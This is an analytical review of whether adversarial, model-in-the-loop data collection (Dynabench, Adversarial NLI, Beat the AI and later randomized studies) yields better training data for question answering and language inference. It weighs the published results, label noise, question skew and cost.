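# Does adversarial data collection with a model in the loop produce better training data?

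## How adversarial collection works and the question Dynabench left open

In adversarial data collection, people write examples for a machine learning dataset while a live model answers them, and they earn a reward for examples the model gets wrong. In standard collection, people write examples for the same task with no model to fool. Researchers in natural language processing adopted the adversarial method mainly to build harder tests. The method also produces thousands of labelled examples, but whether a model learns more from these than from standard examples is a separate question.

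Most of the experiments concern two tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a passage entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In extractive question answering, it answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage.

Researchers built the large training sets for both tasks by crowdsourcing, paying online workers small sums to write thousands of examples. Models trained on these examples soon reached human scores on the accompanying tests. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) points out that models took only about a year to reach human scores on GLUE, a suite of language tasks whose makers had thought it beyond existing methods. Yet the same models failed on simple new cases.

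Part of the trouble was that a worker who has to produce contradictions quickly may fall into the habit of putting "nobody" or "not" in the sentence. A model can then learn that "nobody" signals a contradiction and ignore the passage. This is an annotation artifact, an accidental pattern that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) surveys the evidence. In one 2018 experiment, models that saw only the sentence to be labeled, without the passage, beat strong baselines. Question-answering systems had similar weaknesses. Adding one distracting sentence to a passage could make them answer incorrectly, and most did not maintain their scores on four new test sets for SQuAD, the standard dataset for the task.

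A live model lets writers target such patterns. Someone who notices that the model always answers "contradiction" when a sentence contains "nobody" can write an entailed sentence containing the word and collect the reward. Enough of these sentences in a training set make the shortcut useless. It is harder to predict whether the writers will introduce new shortcuts.

### One round of the loop

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the method to build a large inference dataset, following the usual steps. The researchers first trained a model on standard data. They then showed a passage and a target label to a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. One passage explained that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the target label was "contradiction". The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and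 hand-to-hand combat." The model immediately gave a probability for each label and predicted "entailment". Because this was wrong, the worker's job was finished. If the model had been right, the worker would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds.

An apparent model error may only be the writer's mistake, so other people check the label. If two verifiers agree with the writer, the example counts as a verified fooling example. If they disagree with each other, a third breaks the tie. The melee sentence needed a third verifier because one verifier thought the passage neither entailed nor contradicted it. Writers earned their bonus only for errors the verifiers confirmed.

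At the end of the round, the researchers trained a new model on the fresh data together with the older datasets, and put it in the loop for the next round. This retraining makes the collection dynamic, whereas static adversarial collection keeps the same model in the loop throughout. Question answering needs one change to the procedure, since two people can mark slightly different spans and both be right. The software measures the word overlap between the worker's answer and the model's, using the F1 score, and counts the model as fooled when the overlap is low enough.

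Most of the adversarial training data that Nie and colleagues collected consists of sentences that people wrote while trying to fool a model, but that the model answered correctly. The test sets contain only verified errors, while the training set also includes these correctly answered examples, which nobody verified. Over three rounds, fewer than one in ten collected examples was a verified error.

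### What Dynabench proposed

In September 2020, Facebook, now Meta, launched a public website for the procedure, which it announced in Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020). In the paper that followed, Kiela and colleagues hypothesized that the field would progress faster if researchers evaluated models and collected data dynamically, with humans and models in the loop, than if they used fixed datasets. They started with four tasks: natural language inference (about 170,000 examples by the time of the paper, nearly all from Adversarial NLI), question answering (36,000), sentiment analysis (20,000) and hate speech detection (41,000).

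The case for using adversarial data to test models was straightforward, since a model that people rarely fool is a better model. The Dynabench paper was more cautious about training. It called having a model in the loop "obviously useful for evaluation" but said it was "less clear" whether the data would be useful for training in general. It cited encouraging evidence from Nie and colleagues, who had replaced part of a standard training set with an equal number of adversarial examples and got a better model, especially when the training set was small. But it also cited a 2020 experiment with a related kind of data, in which people had edited existing examples to change the label. Training on the edited examples did not necessarily help a model generalize.

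They also suggested that any benefit may arise simply because writing against a model that responds motivates workers to take more care. If so, some other form of live feedback might work as well as a bonus for model errors.

Three of the objections Kiela and colleagues answered bear directly on training. One is that people trying to trick a model write unnatural text. They accepted this as a real risk, citing question-answering experiments by Bartolo and colleagues in which training on adversarial questions alone hurt performance on ordinary ones, while training on both kinds together maintained or slightly improved it. They advised mixing the two, ideally with text that wasn't written for a dataset. For sentiment analysis, they had also found that workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than workers who started from scratch. In a talk a year later,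 *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) still listed as open questions how unnatural adversarial data is and how much that matters.

Another worry is that the data may depend too heavily on the model in the loop. Examples written to exploit one model's blind spots may be of little value to its successors. Dynabench proposed putting several models with different architectures in the loop at once, in the hope that their shared errors would resemble those of future models. It conceded that this works only if the models are already fairly good at the task, and that even then there is no guarantee.

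Adversarial data also costs more to collect. According to figures that Kiela and colleagues gathered from the makers of each dataset, an adversarial inference example cost about $1.00 to write and validate, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two standard datasets. They expected the gap to widen as models improve and fooling them takes more attempts. They argued that adversarial datasets might last longer as benchmarks, but that doesn't justify the extra cost of using them for training.

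A second model can speed up adversarial collection by suggesting questions and answers to the writers. In his talk, Kiela reported work by Bartolo and colleagues that tried this. Under standard collection, 0.63% of questions produced verified model errors, and each question took 56.3 seconds. Adversarial collection with the assistant raised the share to 6.08% and cut the time to 43.8 seconds. These numbers measure how fast people find errors, not how much a model gains from training on each one.

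Facebook AI (2021) first opened Dynabench to tasks proposed by outsiders, and the project then moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. The old code repository, Facebook Research's *dynabench*, now only redirects visitors there. When it took over, MLCommons counted over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. It later put Dynabench into a joint working group with DataPerf, its series of contests on data quality. Some later uses of the platform did not involve fooling models. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters took all submissions through Dynabench, using it as a leaderboard. The working group's undated page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, sets a target of three new tasks a year and lists finding a sustainable source of funding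 as an objective.

The idea is still well regarded in the field of evaluation. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) cites Dynabench as "the clearest precedent" for benchmarks that update themselves. Amazon set September 30, 2026 as the date for permanently closing Mechanical Turk, the labour market behind the early datasets, after 21 years (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*). Anyone who wants to repeat those experiments will have to recruit writers elsewhere.

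### Better on which test, and at what price

Whether one training set is better than another depends on the test. Suppose people write questions about Wikipedia passages to try to fool a particular model, M, and a question-answering model is then trained on those questions.

The easiest test for a model trained on this data uses new questions from the same loop, written by similar people against the same M. A high score means the trained model has learned to handle things M got wrong, but it may also have learned the habits of people who write against M. Adversarial questions written against a different model are a stricter test, because success on them suggests that M's weaknesses were not unique to M.

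Tests with ordinary questions about the same kind of passage show whether adversarial training made the model worse at answering them. Bartolo and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions alone did. Finally, out-of-domain tests use texts or questions from a different source than the training data. They come closest to what people usually mean by generalization, and results on the other tests predict them poorly. Wang and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to naturally occurring ones, and they found the connection largely unexplored for language.

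Most experimenters compare adversarial and standard sets of the same size, which is the right choice for finding out whether a model learns more from an adversarial example than from a standard one. But someone with a budget wants to know which method gives the better model for the same money. At $1.00 per adversarial example and $0.50 per standard one, the adversarial set would have to produce the better model with half as many examples. That ratio is rough, since the prices are for validated examples and much training data of both kinds isn't validated.

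### What transfer depends on

People who expect adversarial data to help outside the loop that produced it usually assume what statisticians call covariate shift. Two datasets can differ in p(x), which describes how often each input x (such as a passage with a question) occurs, and in p(y|x), which describes the correct answer y for a given input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed. Adversarial writers deliberately change p(x) by seeking inputs that the model gets wrong. As long as the correct answers stay the same, what a model learns from those inputs also holds for them in any other test.

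The assumption can fail because writers who look for model errors tend to produce borderline examples, on which careful people disagree, as the verifiers did about melee weapons. If the people who label a test set label such examples differently from the people who verified the training data, then p(y|x) differs between training and test, and more adversarial data will reinforce the wrong convention.

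Even when the covariate shift assumption holds, a model can fail on inputs that its training set doesn't cover. The assumption fixes the right answer for every input, but the model has to extrapolate from similar inputs to unseen ones, and that works only if similar inputs have related answers. Without an assumption of this kind, any answer to an unseen input is compatible with the training data, so for any training set one can construct a test on which the resulting model fails.

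An invented example shows how much the mix of inputs alone can affect a model's error rate. Suppose questions are either common or rare, the right answers never change, and a model's error rate on each type is 1/√n after n training examples of that type. Standard collection yields 900 common questions and 100 rare ones. Adversarial writers find that the model is weak on the rare type and write 500 of each. The last column gives the adversarial result if each adversarial question costs twice as much and the budget stays the same.

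| Invented error rates | Standard (900 common, 100 rare) | Adversarial, equal number (500 of each) | Adversarial, equal spending (250 of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions | 3.3% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Rare questions | 10.0% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Test with 90% common questions | 4.0% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Test with half of each | 6.7% | 4.5% | 6.3% |

When the two sets have the same number of examples, the adversarial set gives worse results on the test that resembles ordinary questions and clearly better results on the balanced one, although its individual examples are no better or worse than the standard ones. The two sets perform equally when about 83% of the test questions are common. When the sets cost the same, they perform equally at about 55%, and most of the adversarial set's advantage on the balanced test disappears.

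## Question answering: a randomized comparison

### Questions written against three models

Training on adversarial questions can hurt a model's performance on ordinary ones, and the size of the loss depends partly on the strength of the model in the loop. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Beat the AI* by collecting questions against three models. The weakest was BiDAF, a recurrent network that predates large-scale pretraining. It scored 77.5 F1 on SQuAD's validation questions after training on SQuAD, compared with 90.3 for BERT and 93.6 for RoBERTa, which are both pretrained transformers. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and only those that beat the model went into the dataset, which has 10,000 training questions per model.

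As a baseline, the researchers took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. After training on these, RoBERTa scored 82.8 F1 on ordinary SQuAD test questions. It scored 80.0 after training on the questions written against BiDAF, 75.1 after those written against BERT, and 72.1 after those written against RoBERTa itself. BERT's scores fell in nearly the same way.

Testing on SQuAD slightly favours the baseline, because the baseline questions come from SQuAD. Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, favours neither the baseline nor the adversarial sets. On that test, BERT scored 68.2 after training on SQuAD questions and 69.8 after training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weak model. After training on questions written to fool RoBERTa, a strong model, it scored 62.4, about six points below the baseline.

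Training on the adversarial sets greatly improved scores on other adversarial questions. On test questions written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 with SQuAD training, 39.9 with the set written against BiDAF, and 41.0 with the set written against RoBERTa itself. The BiDAF set was almost as useful as the RoBERTa set, which eases the concern in the Dynabench paper that adversarial data becomes outdated along with the model used to collect it. Some of a model's errors are also specific to a single training run. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, it gave exactly the right answer to about 19% of the questions that the original had failed.

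Mixing adversarial questions with ordinary ones removed the loss on SQuAD. When the researchers added each adversarial set separately to the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions, RoBERTa scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on ordinary questions, up from 86.3 with SQuAD alone. On questions written to fool RoBERTa, its score rose from 26.7 to 45.9 with the addition of the set collected using RoBERTa, and to 52.7 with all three sets.

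However, the baseline questions came from different workers, who had written them years earlier under different instructions. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

### Writers assigned at random

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning 741 Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (also a pretrained transformer), and the third wrote questions with no model in the loop. All three drew on the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The model's answer counted as wrong if its F1 overlap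 with the worker's answer was below 40%. Collection took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced roughly 50,000 questions per group.

The researchers then matched the training sets passage by passage. For example, if BERT failed on two of the five adversarial questions about a passage, those two went into the fooling set, two drawn at random from the same five went into the random set, and two of the five standard questions about that passage went into the standard set. Repeating this for every passage with at least one BERT error gave three sets of about 11,300 training questions each. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,600 each.

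The sets leave out every passage on which BERT made no error. On the remaining passages, the dataset sizes imply that BERT got an average of about 2.5 or more of the five questions wrong, so about half or more of the random set also fooled it.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each training set. They tested the models on the adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on generalization in question answering. The table shows averages of their published exact-match scores for the training sets collected with BERT in the loop. An exact-match score is the percentage of answers identical to the reference.

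| Trained model and test | Fooling set | Random set | Standard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 3 adversarial tests | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa, 3 adversarial tests | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| ELECTRA, 3 adversarial tests | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| BERT, 12 MRQA datasets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, 12 MRQA datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, 12 MRQA datasets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

RoBERTa clearly did better on adversarial tests when trained on the fooling set than on the standard set. Its score was 9.1 points higher on the questions written against RoBERTa, 10.2 higher on those written against BERT and 6.3 higher on those written against BiDAF. The other two models gained much less, and BERT did worse on the BiDAF questions with the fooling set than with the standard set.

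On the MRQA datasets, standard questions were better training data for all three models. For BERT, the advantage was statistically significant on 9 of the 12 datasets. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1 with standard data, 30.3 with the random set and 23.5 with the fooling set. On average, BERT scored almost ten points lower with the fooling set than with standard data, but only three points lower with the random set. With ELECTRA in the loop, RoBERTa's averages were closer together, at 45.6 with standard data, 45.0 with the random set and 43.4 with the fooling set.

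The main exception is DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 38.1 when trained on the random set and 24.4 when trained on the standard set. Many of DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic, and its makers collected them with BiDAF in the loop. On Natural Questions, RoBERTa did about equally well with the two sets (48.1 and 47.9), but that dataset supplied the study's passages, so it is hardly out-of-domain.

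### What mixing did this time

Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 questions from Natural Questions that they had used to train the models in the loop. RoBERTa's MRQA average was 46.6 with the original data alone. Adding standard questions raised it to 47.7 and adding random adversarial questions raised it to 47.0, but adding fooling questions lowered it to 42.2. On BioASQ, every addition lowered RoBERTa's score, from 47.7 with the original data alone to 45.7 with the random set, 43.1 with the standard set and 41.2 with the fooling set.

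BERT, by contrast, improved with every kind of added question. Its average was 20.2 with the original data alone, 29.3 with fooling questions added, 33.6 with random ones and 35.4 with standard ones. The ELECTRA results for mixtures are hard to use because ten of the 12 exact-match scores for the mixture with fooling questions are identical to BERT's, which looks like a copying error in the published table.

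These results qualify the reassuring ones from *Beat the AI*, where mixing in SQuAD questions protected scores on SQuAD. Mixing in the original questions likewise kept RoBERTa's score on held-out original questions within a point of its earlier level, even when they were combined with the fooling set. But it did not protect RoBERTa's scores on the MRQA datasets. Mixing preserves performance on the kind of question mixed in, which is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what questions the model will face.

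### Skewed questions or wrong labels

The random set usually beat the fooling set, which is surprising because writers earn bonuses for fooling questions. At the study's rates, each fooling question cost about $0.70 in writers' pay, including pay for failed attempts, compared with $0.15 for a standard question. For language inference, Nie and colleagues found the opposite result, with verified fooling examples being more useful.

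One explanation is that the fooling set has a skewed mix of questions. Each of the BERT-related sets had 1,130 validation questions. In the fooling set, 587 began with "what", against 492 in the random set and 416 in the standard set. The fooling set had fewer questions beginning with "when" (50, against 103 in the random set and 148 in the standard set) and fewer beginning with "who" (159, against 182 and 220). Probably BERT was good at finding dates and names, so writers asked for them less often. A model trained on the fooling set gets fewer such questions and may do worse on tests full of them.

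The DROP result is also consistent with skew. In samples of 100 questions, Kaushik and colleagues found 18 that needed numerical reasoning in the random set, 11 in the fooling set and 7 in the standard set. RoBERTa's DROP scores follow the same order (38.1, 34.1 and 24.4), although with samples this small, the difference between 18 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

The other explanation is that many of the fooling questions have wrong labels. If a writer marks a wrong answer and BERT gives a different one, the question counts as a model error, so wrong labels are more common among the fooling questions than in the full set. Suppose 5% of the writers' answers in the BERT group are wrong and BERT gives a different answer to nearly all of those questions. BERT failed on about 27% of the group's questions, so almost a fifth of the fooling questions would have wrong labels.

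The researchers did little to prevent this. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers threw out a writer's work only if at least 20% of their checked questions were bad. Writers received their bonus for any disagreement, including one caused by their own mistake. One published question from the fooling set is "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which combines two questions but allows only one marked answer.

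*Beat the AI* gives some idea of how common such problems are. Bartolo and colleagues asked three more people to answer each validation and test question. None of the three matched the writer's answer on 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those written against BERT and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers removed these questions from the test sets, although some were probably valid but hard. They did not run this check on the training questions. Since the share grows with the strength of the model in the loop, bad labels may also explain part of the growing loss on ordinary SQuAD questions.

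A skewed mix of questions doesn't explain the results well on its own. If it did, training on fooling questions should work best when the test also consists of fooling questions. On the held-out part of the fooling set, RoBERTa did score slightly higher after training on fooling questions than after training on the random set (49.2 against 48.0), but BERT (34.4 against 37.7) and ELECTRA (40.2 against 42.1) scored lower. Scores varied by several points between runs, so these deficits are uncertain, but the expected advantage is small at best. This suggests that something in the fooling questions makes them poor training data. Wrong labels would have this effect, and so would correct questions that are too hard for the model to learn from. BiDAF, for instance, learned almost nothing from any of the sets in *Beat the AI*.

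The randomized data can separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The same writers produced the random and fooling sets under the same incentives, so the difference between the sets comes from selecting the model's errors. But that selection changes the mix of questions, their difficulty and the rate of wrong labels, and with most labels unchecked, the data can't show how much each contributes. Comparing the random set with the standard set doesn't isolate the effect of the question mix either, because the bonus gave only the adversarial writers a reason to leave their mistakes uncorrected.

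The study has other limits. It covers one round of collection, whereas Wallace and colleagues later ran twenty for language inference. The models are small by today's standards, and all the passages are openings of Wikipedia articles. Writers in the adversarial groups received the live model and the bonus together, so the study can't test the Dynabench paper's suggestion that some other form of live feedback would change their writing just as much.

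### Later experiments with the opposite result

Two later papers report that adversarial data improves out-of-domain scores. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) trained a model on human-written adversarial questions to write many more. Adding its questions to the training data improved results on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets. People fooled the resulting model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the synthetic questions.

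This is good evidence that the recipe works, but weaker evidence about adversarial collection. The researchers compared training on SQuAD alone, SQuAD plus human adversarial questions, and both plus synthetic questions, so each step added data. They didn't test replacing the human adversarial questions with the same number of new standard ones. Labels were a problem here too. Question generators trained only on adversarial data more often produced questions that didn't match their intended answers.

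*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), the experiment with writing assistants that Kiela described in his talk, compares standard and adversarial collection directly. The researchers randomly assigned workers to twenty ways of writing questions, collected 2,000 validated questions with each, and trained ELECTRA separately on each set. Two of the twenty used no assistant, and one of these used standard collection while the other used adversarial collection. The average F1 on the 12 MRQA datasets was 52.0 with standard data and 58.8 with adversarial data. Adversarial data gave a higher score on all 12, although by only 0.1 on SQuAD. On a separate SQuAD test, it gave a slightly lower score, 85.0 against 85.7.

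DROP and SearchQA (quiz-show questions paired with web search results) account for over 40% of the total gain. SearchQA scores varied widely across the twenty sets, from 16.5 to 37.4, and the highest came from a set with no adversarial model in the loop. Without these two datasets, the average gain is still 4.7 points.

The researchers report no repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the difference. But three other pairs of datasets allow the same comparison. For these, an assistant trained on SQuAD suggested questions to both groups of writers.

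| How the assistant chose its suggestions | Standard, MRQA F1 | Adversarial, MRQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Most likely questions first | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions a model answered worst first | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Questions a model was least sure of first | 53.2 | 58.4 |

Adversarial collection is ahead in all four pairs, though by less than a point in one. Each of the sixteen adversarial sets has a higher average than any of the four standard sets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

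The two randomized experiments therefore disagree, partly because they compare different kinds of adversarial data. In *Models in the Loop*, only 1.86% of the adversarial questions written without an assistant fooled the model. Almost all of the set consists of failed attempts, so its closest match in the earlier study is the random set, which trailed standard data by one to three exact-match points. The earlier study's fooling set, which trailed by much more, has no counterpart in *Models in the Loop*.

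A gap still remains, and several differences in design could explain it. In *Models in the Loop*, three people checked every question, and writers earned a bonus only for model errors that the checkers confirmed. This removes the wrong labels and the reward for producing them. Better labels could plausibly turn a deficit of one to three points into a small gain, but probably not into a gain of almost seven.

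The model in the loop was also much stronger. It was a version of ELECTRA trained partly on adversarial and synthetic questions, whereas the BERT in the earlier study was trained on 23,100 ordinary questions and failed on about 27% of what its writers asked. Writers facing BERT could earn money by repeating a few types of question. The stronger model had no such easy weakness, so writers facing it may have varied their questions more. The passages were also longer, at 100 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 100 words, which gives writers more material for a hard question.

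Finally, 2,000 questions is a small training set, and Bartolo and colleagues note that the advantage of adversarial data tends to be larger when data is scarce. When they added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both sets written without an assistant, the adversarial advantage on MRQA shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0. Kaushik and colleagues used more than five times as many questions per set, and at that size the advantage might be even smaller. All of these conditions differed between the two studies, so the results can't show which one mattered most.

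In *Models in the Loop*, adversarial questions took slightly more time and money to collect, but the difference does little to change the conclusion. The median adversarial question took 61.5 seconds to write, compared with 57.2 for the median standard question, so the same writing time would have produced about 7% more standard questions. Few questions fooled the model, so bonuses added little to the cost.

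## Language inference: from three rounds to twenty

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The question-answering experiments compared training sets from a single round of collection. For language inference, Nie and colleagues ran three rounds and collected about 163,000 training examples, 100,000 of them in the last round.

To measure how useful these examples were for training, they built a training set from SNLI and MultiNLI, the two standard datasets, and replaced about 163,000 of its examples with adversarial ones. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on validation examples after training on each version. MultiNLI has a matched validation set, with the same genres of text as its training set, and a mismatched one, with other genres.

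| Validation set | Standard examples only | About 163,000 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round one | 45.1 | 72.6 |
| Adversarial NLI, round two | 26.1 | 42.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round three | 27.1 | 42.0 |
| SNLI | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 89.7 | 89.6 |

Nie and colleagues concluded that adversarial data is more data-efficient than standard data. That is true for the adversarial tests, but on the standard tests no score moved by more than half a point when adversarial examples replaced 163,000 examples from the same source as those tests. The model already had more standard examples than it needed, since training on all 943,000 of them raised the MultiNLI scores by only about a point. The researchers also didn't try removing the 163,000 examples without replacing them, so the adversarial ones may have contributed nothing to the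 standard scores.

Even the large gains on the adversarial tests have other possible causes. SNLI's passages are short image captions, while Adversarial NLI uses longer passages, mostly from Wikipedia in the first two rounds. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER, an ordinary fact-checking dataset that also uses Wikipedia, to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round-one test rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. So some of the round-one gain probably comes from training on Wikipedia text.

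RoBERTa was the model in the loop in rounds two and three, so those tests consist of RoBERTa's own errors. This explains why it started below the 33% expected from guessing. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found signs that such tests are disproportionately hard for the model used to build them. The round-one result is more trustworthy in this respect because that round used BERT in the loop.

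Nie and colleagues also used stress tests that other researchers had written to probe particular weaknesses. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and its scores on antonyms by four to five points. Its scores on negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors changed by less than a point. The model trained with the adversarial data had 163,000 more training examples, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of data.

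The gain on numerical reasoning does fit what the writers did. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), Williams, Thrush and Kiela had an expert classify all 3,200 validation examples by the reasoning they require. The share involving numbers fell from 40.8% in round one to 20.3% in round three, while the share relying on basic inferences such as negation, conjunction and comparison rose from 31.4% to 50.2%. Dynamic collection should produce this kind of shift, because writers look for another weakness as the model improves on numbers. However, round three also added news, fiction and other new sources, which may explain part of the change.

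Nie and colleagues also compared verified fooling examples with the same number of unverified examples. The verified ones were much better training data, and in the later rounds, models trained on the unverified ones did no better than chance. They appear to have measured this on Adversarial NLI's own validation sets, which favour verified fooling examples because they contain nothing else. Label quality may explain why fooling examples did so much worse in question answering, where Kaushik and colleagues left most labels unchecked.

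### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three rounds can't show what would happen if collection went on for years. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) approximated long-term collection by shrinking the task. They used only ten paragraphs from old books on Project Gutenberg, on subjects such as the physics of sound, experiments on yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. With so few paragraphs, a few hundred new examples were enough to improve the model noticeably. Writers composed sentences that a paragraph either entailed or did not entail. Using two labels instead of the usual three avoided many disputes about borderline cases.

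The study compared standard, static adversarial and dynamic adversarial data collection. Both adversarial methods started with the same RoBERTa model, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, but only the dynamic method retrained it after each round. Each method produced 550 examples a round for twenty rounds.

By the last round, the writing differed visibly between arms. For example, a writer in the standard arm stated that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a writer in the dynamic arm stated that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which a reader can only work out by counting.

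In all three arms, Wallace and colleagues kept an example only if three out of three people, or four out of five, agreed on its label. This left 7,684 standard examples, 7,102 static ones and 6,911 dynamic ones, so the adversarial arms had slightly less training data. Each worker could write for only one arm, but they don't mention assigning workers at random, so the groups may have differed in skill.

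For the main test, three of the researchers wrote 680 examples and five colleagues from the field wrote another 320, all about the same ten paragraphs and without a model. Fifteen crowd workers then labelled each example, and the researchers removed the 21 for which too few workers chose the intended label.

After each of the first four rounds, the standard data gave the most accurate model. The standard model's accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After twenty rounds, the dynamic model reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the standard model, which puts the standard model at about 79%. The static model finished in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%, so the best model still made more than twice as many errors, even with about 700 training examples per paragraph.

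The ranking was the same for ALBERT, which played no part in the collection. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, 83.1% with the standard set, 84.6% with the static set and 85.8% with the dynamic set. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the dynamic set than with the standard set, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Some of the benefit therefore seems specific to the kind of model in the loop, though most of it carries over to ALBERT.

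Dynamic examples cost about twice as much as standard ones because workers took longer to write and check them, so ten dynamic rounds would cost about as much as twenty standard rounds. Wallace and colleagues argue that it is still better to buy a few dynamic examples than many standard ones, because the standard model stopped improving early. This applies only if the budget is large enough to get past the crossover, where dynamic collection overtakes standard collection. If the budget covers only four standard rounds, standard collection gives the better model.

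### The coverage objection

Adversarial writers look for a model's errors, so they may neglect the skills it has already mastered. Bowman and Dahl (2021) raised this objection to adversarial tests in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that keeping only the examples a model fails can remove whole skills that the task requires. They also expected the remaining examples to be less diverse, concentrated on a few types of failure. Wallace and colleagues took up the objection for training data, where the danger is that a model trained on such examples never learns the missing skills.

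They compared the three sets after cutting each to 6,911 examples.

| Measure | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that never sees the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
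| Share entailed when nearly all words come from the paragraph | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The dynamic set appears more varied and complex than the standard set, with fewer annotation artifacts, but length alone could explain the greater variety. Dynamic examples are 20% longer, and longer sentences contain more distinct words, yet the set has only 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs.

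The accuracy of a model that sees only the sentence also depends on how balanced the labels are. Always guessing "not entailed" would be right for 58.5% of the standard examples and 54.6% of the dynamic ones. The artifact model beats that guess by 16.9 points on the standard set and 15.1 on the dynamic set, a much smaller difference than the one in the table.

The similarity scores are most relevant to the objection. For each example, Wallace and colleagues found the most similar other example in the set, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Dynamic examples were the least alike. Static examples were slightly more alike than standard ones, as one would expect if writers facing a fixed model keep exploiting the same weaknesses. Retraining the model seems to prevent this.

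These measurements give only indirect evidence of which reasoning skills a set covers. The expert test is better evidence because it was designed to include many kinds of inference and its examples weren't selected for model errors. If the dynamic set hadn't covered important skills, the model trained on it should have done badly on that test.

However, Wallace and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem. Bowman and Dahl were concerned about datasets that keep only the examples the model got wrong, but all three of these training sets kept every example whose label people agreed on, including those the model got right. The models had also already been trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, so they didn't depend on the new data for easy skills. The results therefore provide little evidence about training a model from scratch on verified errors alone.

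### Why the lead changed hands

Standard data led at first and then fell behind, and a different mix of examples doesn't by itself explain this. Suppose the mix in each arm stays fixed and the error rate on each type of example falls as 1/√n, as in the invented numbers used earlier. Ten times as much data then divides every error rate by √10 in both arms, so whichever arm led before still leads. The models' earlier training complicates this a little by giving them a head start on some types. But a crossover is much easier to explain if new examples lose value faster in one arm than in the other.

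This could happen if writers in the standard arm start to repeat themselves. They have no reason to look for a new idea on the seven-hundredth sentence about the same paragraph, while writers in the dynamic arm stop earning bonuses for tricks the model has learned. Sentences in the dynamic arm did grow steadily more complex grammatically over the twenty rounds, while those in the other two arms did not.

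Repetition doesn't explain why the static arm overtook the standard arm, though, because the static arm's sentences were at least as repetitive, judging by shared words. Wallace and colleagues suggest that hard examples are difficult to learn from in small numbers but valuable in large ones. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) supports this with a mathematical analysis of a simple neural network whose training set has to be cut down. Keeping the easy examples produces a better network when data is scarce, and keeping the hard ones does when data is abundant.

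Neither explanation predicts when the crossover will occur on another task. Here it occurred after roughly 1,500 checked examples per arm. In the question-answering experiment with writing assistants, adversarial data was already ahead at 2,000 questions, and its advantage shrank when the researchers added ordinary questions.

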